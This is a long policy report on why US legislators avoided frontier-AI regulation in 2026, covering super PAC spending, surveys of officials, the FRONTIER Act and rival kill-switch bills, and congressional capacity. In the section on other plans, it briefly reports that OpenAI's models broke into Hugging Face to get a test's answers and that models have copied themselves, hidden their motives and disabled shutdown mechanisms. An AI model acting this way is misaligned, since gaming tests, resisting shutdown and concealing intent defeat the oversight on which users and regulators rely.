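Some candidates used the industry's hostility to their advantage. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, had sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. He criticised AI super PACs and technology billionaires in his campaign for the state Senate and won his primary. According to Tech Oversight, Democratic campaigns and their allies mentioned the big technology companies in only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024. They ran many such advertisements in 2026. Axios concluded after the June primaries that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic.

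That conclusion fits the candidates who spoke up, but nobody can count those who decided not to. A state legislator who watched the attack on Bores and then left an AI bill to a colleague would not appear in any spending report. Chamon and Kaplan argued that a successful threat requires no spending, so a low total may mean either that politicians were unafraid or that they were careful. Accounts from legislators' staff provide separate evidence of this fear.

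### What research on outside spending has found

Decades of research have found that money influences legislators less than most people expect. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and roll-call votes. In roughly three of every four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes or were associated with votes in the opposite direction. Legislators' own beliefs, their party and their voters explained far more of how they voted.

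Their review covers recorded votes and legally limited contributions to candidates, but not the unlimited outside spending that began in 2010. A donor who persuades a committee chair to leave a bill off the agenda would not show up in any of the studies it reviews.

The best evidence on unlimited spending comes from the states. In 2010, the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed corporations to spend without limit on elections, overturning bans in about half the states. The rest had no ban. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) uses this difference as a natural experiment. For each state that lost its ban, it combines states that never had one into a comparison group whose policies followed a similar path before 2010, then checks whether the two diverged afterward.

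States that lost their bans did adopt policies friendlier to corporations on subjects with broad effects on corporate welfare. Gilens and colleagues found no sign of a change on subjects that mattered little to corporations. This pattern makes it less likely that the states were becoming more conservative for other reasons, and it is good evidence that outside spending affects what governments do.

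That comparison doesn't show whether the spending changed legislators' minds or changed who got elected. Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, compared the same two groups of states and found that *Citizens United* raised Republicans' chances in state House races by about four percentage points. If that estimate is right, at least part of the policy change came from new legislators with different views, not from incumbents who feared the spending.

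Research on campaigning also suggests why the AI networks put most of their money into primaries. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate in general elections. Most of these experiments tested canvassing, telephone calls and mail, so they provide less evidence about television. Persuasion was easier in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. A threat to spend in the primary should therefore worry a legislator more than the same threat in November, particularly in a safe seat where the primary is the only real contest.

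The force of such a threat in 2028 depends on whether donors will give again. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million left, enough for two campaigns on the scale of the one against Bores. Its rival Public First said in October that Leading the Future's biggest backers were withdrawing. Public First had an interest in saying so, but the claim's accuracy would matter to a politician deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill in 2027.

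## What officials and their staff say about their reasons

Candidates and their staff could explain why a candidate whom nobody attacked said nothing about AI, which spending reports can't show. But a politician who admits to fearing a donor looks weak, so most people who talk about this fear attribute it to somebody else.

### Fear of the super PACs

An exception came in December 2025, when the manager of a Democrat's campaign in a competitive House primary told HuffPost anonymously that AI wasn't a big enough issue with voters "to risk getting on their radar", meaning Leading the Future's. The article, which the Institute for Family Studies excerpted, also reported that operatives in both parties privately named three forces that every campaign in a competitive primary had to take into account: Leading the Future, the cryptocurrency industry and pro-Israel groups. Leading the Future had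 named only Alex Bores as a target by then, so its threat seems to have influenced at least one campaign before the group had spent much money, as Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts.

The manager gave two reasons: taking a position risked attracting the group, and voters would not reward it. The statement is therefore evidence of voters' lack of interest as much as of fear. The manager added that this could change if anger about AI kept growing. Voters did turn against data centres in 2026, but candidates responded by talking about data centres, so the same reasoning may still have kept them quiet about frontier models.

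One manager's account isn't enough to show how common this reasoning was, and nobody can check whether the candidate had anything to say about AI. But the manager gained nothing by making the remark, unlike the people who have described the same fear under their own names.

According to Newsday (2026), Bores warned that the spending against him would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from trying to regulate AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, said his group wanted candidates to know that they could discuss AI policy without "the Death Star" arriving to destroy them (NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*).

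The threat both men described also brought them support. Chris Larsen, the billionaire who paid for advertisements supporting Bores, said he did so because OpenAI was threatening to punish candidates who wanted sensible regulation, as a warning to others. Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic, so he may have had other reasons.

Leading the Future also benefits if politicians believe it is dangerous, but its co-leader Josh Vlasto said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) that the group wanted a consistent national framework and supported New York's RAISE Act. Governor Hochul had secured weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties before she signed the act, and CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version. A cautious legislator could conclude that it is safe to vote for a modest AI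 law but not to write a strict one.

Molly White, who belongs to neither network, told Michigan Public that she expected the winning side to use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". After Bores lost, some people feared that politicians would become even more reluctant to regulate AI, according to The New Republic. A legislator who keeps hearing such predictions could decide to stay quiet without being threatened, even if Leading the Future had no intention of attacking anyone else.

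### Candidates who say they are not afraid

When Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, published his AI plan, he told The New Republic that he was not afraid of the AI super PACs, the pro-Israel group AIPAC "or any of the others". Nathan Sage, a Democrat running for the Senate in Iowa, was among the first candidates to support Sanders's moratorium on data centres. He told HuffPost that people would pour money into the race whatever he did, and that he had to do what was right.

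Progressive operatives gave HuffPost a reason to take such statements seriously, which is that candidates like these can expect expensive attacks whatever their views on AI and so risk little by making one more enemy. A moderate whom no group has noticed has more to lose. If the operatives are right, the candidates who sound bravest will mostly be those who already have powerful opponents, and their statements will be weak evidence of how other politicians feel.

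These candidates also face pressure from construction unions, which HuffPost reported had come to rely heavily on data-centre projects for jobs. Unions matter a great deal to Democrats, so a Democrat who doesn't fear the super PACs may still hesitate to support a moratorium.

### Members who wanted to know more

Other legislators have said that they or their colleagues did not know enough to act. In the Los Angeles Times article *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023), Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, urged patience and said members needed to understand the technology better before they wrote policy.

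Representative Ted Lieu gave a more specific reason in 2024, when he co-chaired the House's task force on AI. A year earlier he had said that frontier models frightened him and had called for regulation, but he now told Politico that being scared was not enough to justify legislation and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Lieu was taking a position rather than avoiding one, because he stated a view that critics could hold against him and said what would change it.

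He has since sponsored a frontier-AI bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In a 2026 interview that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted, he welcomed a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan but objected to a provision that would override state laws on model development for three years. He wanted any federal standard to be a floor that states could exceed, arguing that nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years. His answer fits the sincere-disagreement explanation, which predicts that legislators will name the clause they oppose and give a reason.

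Obernolte, a California Republican, moved in a similar direction. In 2024 he thought it would be wrong to require licences for frontier models and made fun of the idea of an army of evil robots. His 2026 bill with Trahan would let the federal government intervene in the release of AI models.

These changes fit the view that members were waiting for evidence. Carson told CNBC that he had seen more bills as people grew worried about the capabilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable. If members had asked for proof only to avoid a decision, they could have kept asking for more. But Politico reported in 2024 that a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta had persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings, so lobbying may have contributed to Lieu's and Obernolte's doubts. Voters' growing concern may also have contributed to their later bills.

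### Members who built careers on AI

Some ambitious members of Congress have taken up AI, which suggests that speaking about it is not simply dangerous. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom*, a July 2026 article, describes several of them. Obernolte, a former computer scientist and game developer, became the House Republicans' policy chair that year. His predecessor, Kevin Hern, endorsed him partly because he understood AI, a subject on which Hern saw "quite a deficiency in Congress". Trahan was planning to run for vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, and Josh Hawley had made opposition to AI companies central to his politics.

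Hern's remark helps explain why many legislators stay silent even though a few have built careers on AI. Expertise on AI gives a member influence because few colleagues have it, and that advantage would shrink if hundreds of members developed it. The posts are also scarce. A junior member with no technical background cannot expect to gain as much as Obernolte did by making the same speeches.

Colleagues rather than voters award these posts, which makes the posts worth less to members who might lose their seats. Hawley does not face re-election until 2030. Members who speak up can also lose support among colleagues, as Trahan found when some Democrats criticised her because her draft limited state regulation. NOTUS reports mixed results for candidates who campaigned on the subject. Bores, for example, lost.

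None of these members admitted to ambition. Obernolte told NOTUS he hadn't "really thought about" whether AI had helped his career. Trahan said she didn't think about her work in terms of good politics. Politicians seem about as reluctant to say they spoke for advantage as to say they kept quiet for safety, so their own accounts understate both motives.

### Party leaders and the election calendar

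Members' advisers sometimes blame the leadership. In *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026), five Democratic strategists and pollsters attributed their party's hesitation to big money, timid leaders, short-term campaign incentives and free-market economic instincts. One of them, Alyssa Cass, who had advised Bores, complained that leaders wouldn't look "more than five inches in front of their face".

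Another was Adam Carlson, the pollster who told Axios that Democrats were "overly cautious" and that JD Vance could embarrass them by backing a data-centre moratorium first, so the two articles rely partly on the same source. People who work on campaigns for a living and want the party to campaign on AI are also likely to call its caution timid when it might be prudent. But they know the leaders they are criticising, and their explanation doesn't depend on ordinary members being afraid.

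Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Bloomberg Government that parties have less appetite in a midterm year for sweeping laws that might look like a victory for the other side. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Michigan Public in June 2026 that the main dispute had been over whether to spend much time on federal AI legislation at all, and that he saw little energy going into writing standards before the election. If the election calendar, rather than donor pressure, is the main obstacle, work on those standards should speed up in 2027 even if the super PACs still have money to spend.

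### What officials say in surveys

Officials have less reason to hide their views in a survey that publishes only totals. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, town and city officials, one of 524 people in 2022 and one of 504 in 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

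Just over half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Most had an opinion on regulation anyway, and only 16% opposed it across the two surveys. A politician who feels uninformed may therefore still have a position. Officials were less definite about particular policies. On 10 of the 16 policy questions, at least a fifth chose the neutral answer, and 34% did so on immigration reform for AI developers. If members of Congress are similar, some of their vagueness about particular rules is genuine. But these officials had little reason to fear AI donors, since local governments do not regulate frontier models and the super PACs did not yet exist.

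Few state legislators answer questionnaires. For *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 of them to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices responded, a rate of about 2%. Republicans were overrepresented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Of those who responded, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. However, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government rules to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

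Jacobson and colleagues also studied how several state AI laws passed, and the Idaho case shows how such a difference can stay hidden. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican legislator, proposed barring courts from using software to decide who could leave jail before trial unless its makers could show that it was free from bias. Opponents denied that racial bias was a problem. Chaney dropped the requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect the software, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. Its members agreed that the software needed rules, but a stricter bill would have divided them. When a member of Congress says only that AI needs guardrails, the vague wording may, like Chaney's amendment, hold together people who would disagree about anything more specific.

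The 2% response rate matters more than the small sample. Legislators who ignore a questionnaire about AI may be the same ones who avoid the subject in public. If so, the survey provides the least evidence about the legislators whose silence needs explaining.

An earlier experiment, described in Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), avoided this problem by recording what legislators did. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the country about AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions and tracked who clicked on the links or signed up for an online seminar. Legislators who received a story, such as one about a man wrongfully arrested after facial recognition misidentified him, responded about 30% more often than those who received only a description of the organisation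 behind the emails. Factual briefings worked equally well.

Legislators from states that had not yet passed any AI law were significantly more likely to respond, so lack of knowledge seems a better explanation for their inaction than lack of interest. However, clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and legislators in chambers with more staff and longer sessions responded much more, so time and help may matter as much as curiosity.

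The Gongwer-Werth poll regularly surveys Ohio legislators, who answer anonymously. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 40 members answered in March 2026, about 30% of the 132 seats. Most used AI in their work, but there was confusion and indecision over how to regulate it and who should do so. Because the answers were anonymous, this indecision suggests that fear of donors isn't the only reason legislators avoid taking positions. Individual members may not have made up their minds, or members with firm views may have disagreed with one another.

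None of these surveys asked legislators whether they were afraid of a super PAC, and legislators might not answer a direct question honestly even if promised anonymity. A list experiment would protect them better. A researcher could show half the legislators four ordinary reasons for not taking a position on AI and ask only how many apply to them. The other half would see the same four reasons and a fifth, that an outside group might spend against them. If the average answers were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of legislators would have been afraid of such spending, and the researcher usually couldn't tell which ones.

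The method needs many participants. If answers typically varied by about one reason from person to person, the 30% estimate from a sample of 129 would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points, too wide to rule out zero. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 1,500 participants, or a fifth of all state legislators. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the margin would be about 17 points even if all of them answered.

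## How Congress handled frontier AI in 2026

Between June and December 2026, members of Congress had unusually good reasons to say how they would regulate frontier AI. OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company, people inside the industry warned of catastrophe, and an election gave the other party control of both chambers. If legislators had been quiet mainly for lack of information or interest, these events should have led many to support particular bills. Many did talk, but few sponsored or cosponsored a bill, and neither chamber held a floor vote on one.

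### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it ran to 269 pages. The draft would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out plans to manage risks before they released new models, and to report serious safety incidents. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, $100 million a year for three years to write voluntary standards. It would also have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

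President Trump had signed an executive order that week suggesting that companies give the government their newest models for a 30-day review before release. According to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, AI companies hoped the order would help them persuade Congress to pass a broader law. OpenAI's Sam Altman toured Capitol Hill to promote his company's plan for federal oversight. The same article described the chances of any bill passing in 2026 as already shrinking by the day. At least some of the industry's lobbying in June therefore supported a federal law, though on its own terms.

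Most critics of the draft objected to its clause overriding state laws. Trahan's office acknowledged that the clause would override a new California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

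Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows a much narrower clause on state laws. States could not place new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce their general laws. California's rule on training data would probably have survived, since it does not concern catastrophic risk. But the summary gives no end date for the restriction, so the new clause may have been more lasting than the old one.

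Most of the bill applies only to the biggest companies. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to employ a government-licensed outside verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

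The bill's strongest power is an emergency order. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. Catastrophic here means a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary can then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, or for 90 days on a written finding, and can renew the order only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can appeal to the federal courts in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

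Sponsoring this bill means taking a definite position, since critics can attack each of those numbers, and few members did so. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists Obernolte and five co-sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats in all. Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gives the same six names. All six had also backed the June draft, so the concession on state laws had not yet won a new sponsor.

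### Four other plans

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their own bill much earlier. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, including the risk that people lose control of it. Developers who did not take part could not release their models, even as free downloads, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to PolicyRisk. Blumenthal was the only co-sponsor for almost six months, until Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, joined in March 2026. One of the 28 members of the Commerce Committee, which has to approve the bill, had co-sponsored it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

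In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* is probably about their bill. Lawmakers introduced the bill in that article the week OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. One practical difficulty, according to the article, is that models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling shutdown mechanisms.

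Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, also had a kill-switch bill, but his would leave the companies in control of the switch. Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chairman, but they had not released it by mid-September.

| Plan | Sponsors | Who would hold the power | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Department of Commerce | Suspend or restrict a model for up to 90 days at a time |
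| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D), Blackburn (R) | Department of Energy | Evaluate models and fine developers who release them without complying |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown |
| Kennedy bill | Kennedy (R) | The companies | Switch off their own models |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Not public by mid-September | Not public by mid-September |

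All five plans would have let a legislator say they supported safeguards, but anyone drafting the law would have had to choose among them. Three of them each name a different department, and the choice was disputed. Trahan said at a Washington event in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." The FRONTIER Act would also make Commerce's orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. As written, that would conflict with the shutdown power that Lieu and Moran wanted for Homeland Security. The choice of a department has no obvious midpoint, like the choice of a capital from three cities in Aragones and Postlewaite's example.

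### September

During Congress's summer break, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. The warning jolted some lawmakers. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Lieu repeated his call for a kill switch. LaCasse noted that California's legislature had passed such a requirement two years earlier, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

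Trump, who called the alarm a hoax, wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. Three months earlier, he had issued an order asking them to submit their models for review, so Republicans who wanted to follow his position could not be sure what it was.

Speaker Mike Johnson, who wanted the companies to regulate themselves, said the next day that Congress could not impose a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its edge over China. Neither of the main House bills would have imposed one. By arguing against a moratorium, Johnson avoided the harder question of whether the largest developers should have to be audited, though he had been open about his view that companies did not need the government to slow them down. He and Trump planned to summon AI executives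 to the White House instead.

Roll Call recorded different answers from leading Republican senators that same Tuesday. Thune thought his bill with Klobuchar was the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would make any progress. His deputy, John Barrasso, doubted that any bill would get a vote, citing a tight timetable and other priorities. Cruz said his committee was working hard towards a session to amend and approve AI bills, if the two parties could agree. Hawley wanted to make the administration's informal testing formal and permanent.

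AI barely came up at the Republicans' policy lunch that day, which is modest evidence against the view that these senators were afraid of donors, since frightened members should speak more freely in private. The lunch is better explained by AI being a low priority, or by leaders not wanting to expose a split. But what dozens of senators say over lunch often reaches reporters, so a senator worried about a super PAC would have reason to be careful there too.

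House Democrats demanded that the recess be delayed so the House could deal with AI. Members could support that demand without choosing between the bills by Trahan and Lieu. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was similarly careful because some Democrats disliked the restriction on states in Trahan's bill. He pointed to her work as an example of what the party was doing.

On 16 September, ten members wrote to House leaders asking for immediate legislation. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists seven Democrats and three Republicans. One of the Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick, represents a Pennsylvania district that Kamala Harris carried in 2024, so an electorally exposed member was willing to speak. The signers called the recent incidents warning shots and said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills.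 They asked leaders to advance "these bills" but did not single one out in the passages Trahan's office published. Only three of the ten, Trahan, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Lieu, another signer, had a competing bill. The other six may have preferred his, or they may have wanted to call for action without committing to a text.

Kennedy tried a different route on the same day. He planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which needs no recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. Usually only the objector goes on record. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill was certainly impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

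By the end of the month the bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled, and members went home to campaign.

### After the midterms

AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign that gave Democrats both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith still expects the result to affect AI policy, and thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, which Smith attributes to the change in Congress. If investors do expect stricter rules, the industry has more reason to spend money fighting them in 2028.

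On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Every bill that has not passed dies when the new Congress meets in January, so the summary was more useful as an early attempt to shape the bill that the next majority takes up than as a push for a vote in 2026.

Lieu and Obernolte's other joint project, a package of proposals that grew out of the House task force they once co-led, also looked like preparation for the next Congress. PYMNTS (2026) called it something of a placeholder until January. Several House committees would each have had to consider and vote on the sections under their authority.

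Other members found it easier to express worry than to back a particular bill. Amram counted 162 worried members in the incoming Congress, but only nine members had sponsored or co-sponsored either the FRONTIER Act or the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, going by the lists above. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Amram counted newly elected members who could not have sponsored either bill, and some sitting members may have backed Lieu and Moran instead. Sponsors of bipartisan bills also sometimes limit co-sponsors to keep the parties balanced, as the three-and-three split on the FRONTIER Act suggests. But the gap is so large that these explanations probably don't account for all of it.

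### Britain without super PACs

Britain also put off a law on frontier AI, and its campaign rules do not allow anything like Leading the Future. Those rules limit what parties, candidates and outside groups may spend at a general election. A party that contests every seat in Great Britain can spend about £34 million nationally, less than half of what Leading the Future's main committee raised. British law also bans paid political advertising on television.

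The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in weaker language, saying ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". By the end of 2025 they had not published a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had held it back to stay close to the Trump administration, and in June that they now wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

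By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support had little effect on the legislative timetable, because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time. Labour had won 411 of the 650 seats, so ministers could almost certainly have passed a bill if they had introduced one.

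American campaign money could in theory have affected Britain by influencing the Trump administration, which British ministers wanted to please, but Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025, six months after the first reported delay. The British case therefore shows that delay can happen without super PACs. It does not rule out industry influence, because technology companies could still lobby British ministers and promise investment, neither of which the spending limits cover. Super PACs may also have made a difference in the United States by adding to obstacles that would have existed anyway.

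### Silence, disagreement and agenda control

The strongest argument for calling the congressional record silence is that members committed themselves to very little. Nearly a third of the incoming Congress had expressed serious concern, yet the main House bill had six sponsors and the main Senate bill had three. When the warnings came in September, members responded with speeches, a letter and a demand about the calendar. They could defend all of these to almost any voter without taking a view on whether Commerce or Homeland Security should be able to switch off a model. Even the majority leader's bill had no public text for critics to attack.

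Silence is a weaker explanation of why nothing passed. Leaders had not scheduled any of these bills, so most members never faced a decision that their silence could have changed. House members can bypass their leaders with a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor if 218 members sign, but they can start one only after a committee has held the bill for 30 legislative days. On 21 July, two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026). Even if 218 members had wanted a vote on the FRONTIER Act, they could hardly have forced one before the election.

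The evidence for open disagreement is stronger, because so many people named the clause they objected to. Preemption had divided Republicans since at least December 2025, when Senator Steve Daines of Montana told Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, that senators had thoughtful views on both sides. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said in the spring that even those who agreed on some preemption did not agree on how much. Maria Cantwell refused a weak federal standard, and Lieu wanted any federal standard to be a minimum. The change to the FRONTIER Act between June and July is especially good evidence, because people who object to a clause for sincere reasons should care when it changes, and the sponsors evidently expected enough of them to care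 to justify a rewrite. Trahan's office later listed safety organisations and industry stakeholders among the revised bill's supporters.

But a dispute over a clause doesn't have to stop a bill, because legislators can vote on the clause separately, as the Senate did in July 2025 when it voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. And a member who wants no law at all can always find a clause to object to. The revised bill did not gain new sponsors right away. That is consistent with some of the objections being excuses, but two months in an election year was a short time to find sponsors.

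Agenda control fits the House better than either of the other readings. Speaker Johnson openly opposed new federal rules, and his allies decide what reaches the floor. According to the September letter, committees had approved dozens of AI bills that were still waiting for a vote. Most were probably about other uses of AI, since the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, but their number suggests that bipartisan agreement was not enough to get a vote. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill met a similar obstacle in the Senate, where it had been before Cruz's committee for almost a year while Cruz worked on a competing text.

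Agenda control may not be separate from silence, because leaders often keep a question off the floor when their members don't want to vote on it. Barrasso's doubts about a vote don't show whether senators disliked the proposals or feared going on record. Johnson's case is clearer because he gave his own reason, competition with China, and held to it while members of both parties publicly asked him for a vote.

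The House failed to act mostly because its leaders did not want a law, and the Senate mostly because the people who did want one could not agree on its terms. Thune, unlike Johnson, was trying to write a bill, and he and Cruz controlled the floor and the committee it needed, but they could not produce a text that enough Democrats accepted. Silence was the most common behaviour in both chambers, but it probably mattered less than these two causes, and mainly because it made it easier for leaders to wait. Johnson would have had a harder time if a hundred Republicans had been asking him for a vote on a particular bill, but only a handful were.

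Donor pressure could have shaped all three. Industry money may have influenced which clauses members objected to or how leaders used their powers, and the public record of these months would not show it. However, Leading the Future did not target the sponsors of the federal bills, and the members who spoke out in September did so while AI groups were still spending on the election.

In January, Cantwell would normally take over the Senate Commerce Committee from Cruz, and Democrats will decide what reaches the House floor. If Johnson was the main obstacle in the House, a successor to the FRONTIER Act should get a committee vote there in 2027, even though Trump could still veto it. If Democratic leaders also say the calendar is too crowded, it is more likely that their members would rather not vote.

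## What silence does to legislative capacity

If House Democrats bring a successor to the FRONTIER Act to a committee vote in 2027, the staff who write it will first have to decide whether a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations still identifies the most powerful models, what an auditor should test, and whether the Commerce Department has people who can judge the results. Political scientists call a legislature's ability to do this work legislative capacity. If members of Congress avoid a subject for years, Congress will pass no law on it in that time and may write a worse one when it finally tries.

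### How scholars measure capacity

In *Checks in the Balance*, Bolton and Thrower define capacity as a legislature's resources combined with its policymaking powers. Resources are easier to count. Scholars look at how much the legislative branch spends, how many people work for its committees, how long they stay, and what expert offices it has. For American states, many scholars use an index by the political scientist Peverill Squire, which compares each legislature's pay, staff and session length with those of Congress.

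Counting a legislature's output is a less reliable measure of its capacity. Congress enacted 713 public laws in 1987–88 and 274 in 2023–24, partly because leaders packed many bills into a few long ones. A legislature with excellent staff may also pass nothing because its members disagree. Hearings can make a legislature look busier than it is, because a senator can question an AI executive on television for five minutes without revealing how they would vote.

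*Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2016) tests whether congressional resources matter by counting the executive orders presidents issued from 1905 to 2013. A president who faces a hostile Congress has the most to gain from acting alone. But a Congress with enough staff can write detailed laws that leave him little discretion, and can check whether he follows them. Congress did not always have that staff. In 1914 the committees of both chambers together employed slightly more than 300 people, and until 1946 they typically borrowed experts from the agencies they oversaw. A law that year let each committee hire up to four professional staff, and the total number of committee staff nearly doubled by 1950.

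The pattern of executive orders changed at about the same time. Before 1945, presidents issued 55% more orders a year when the other party held at least one chamber than when their own party held both. From 1945 on, they issued 10% fewer. When Bolton and Thrower replaced the two periods with yearly figures for legislative spending and committee staff, they found that the effect of divided government depended on both. The contrast between the periods is more convincing than either figure alone. Government was divided in only six of the 40 years studied before 1945, and the later effect is small and loses statistical significance if the second period starts in 1946.

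Capacity has since fallen, according to LaPira, Drutman and Kosar's *Congress Overwhelmed* (2020). It describes congressional staff as fewer, less expert and less experienced than those of the executive branch or the lobbying firms, which leaves members dependent on both for information. *Congressional Capacity Brief*, based on surveys of nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019, puts Congress's capacity to govern at its lowest in generations. One reason is turnover. A report by Furnas and LaPira, published by LegBranch, calls Congress a funnel to lucrative lobbying jobs. An aide who spends two years learning how AI evaluations work can therefore expect AI companies to offer better pay.

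The best-known loss was the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. A board with equal numbers from each party governed it. Its reports usually compared options without recommending one, so members could learn from a report without having to accept or reject its conclusion. After winning both chambers in 1994, Republicans cut House committee staff by about a third and stopped funding the office, which closed in 1995. The office had cost about $22 million a year, or a little under $50 million in today's money. The two AI networks had spent $72 million on federal races by early November 2026, enough to run the office for about a year and a half.

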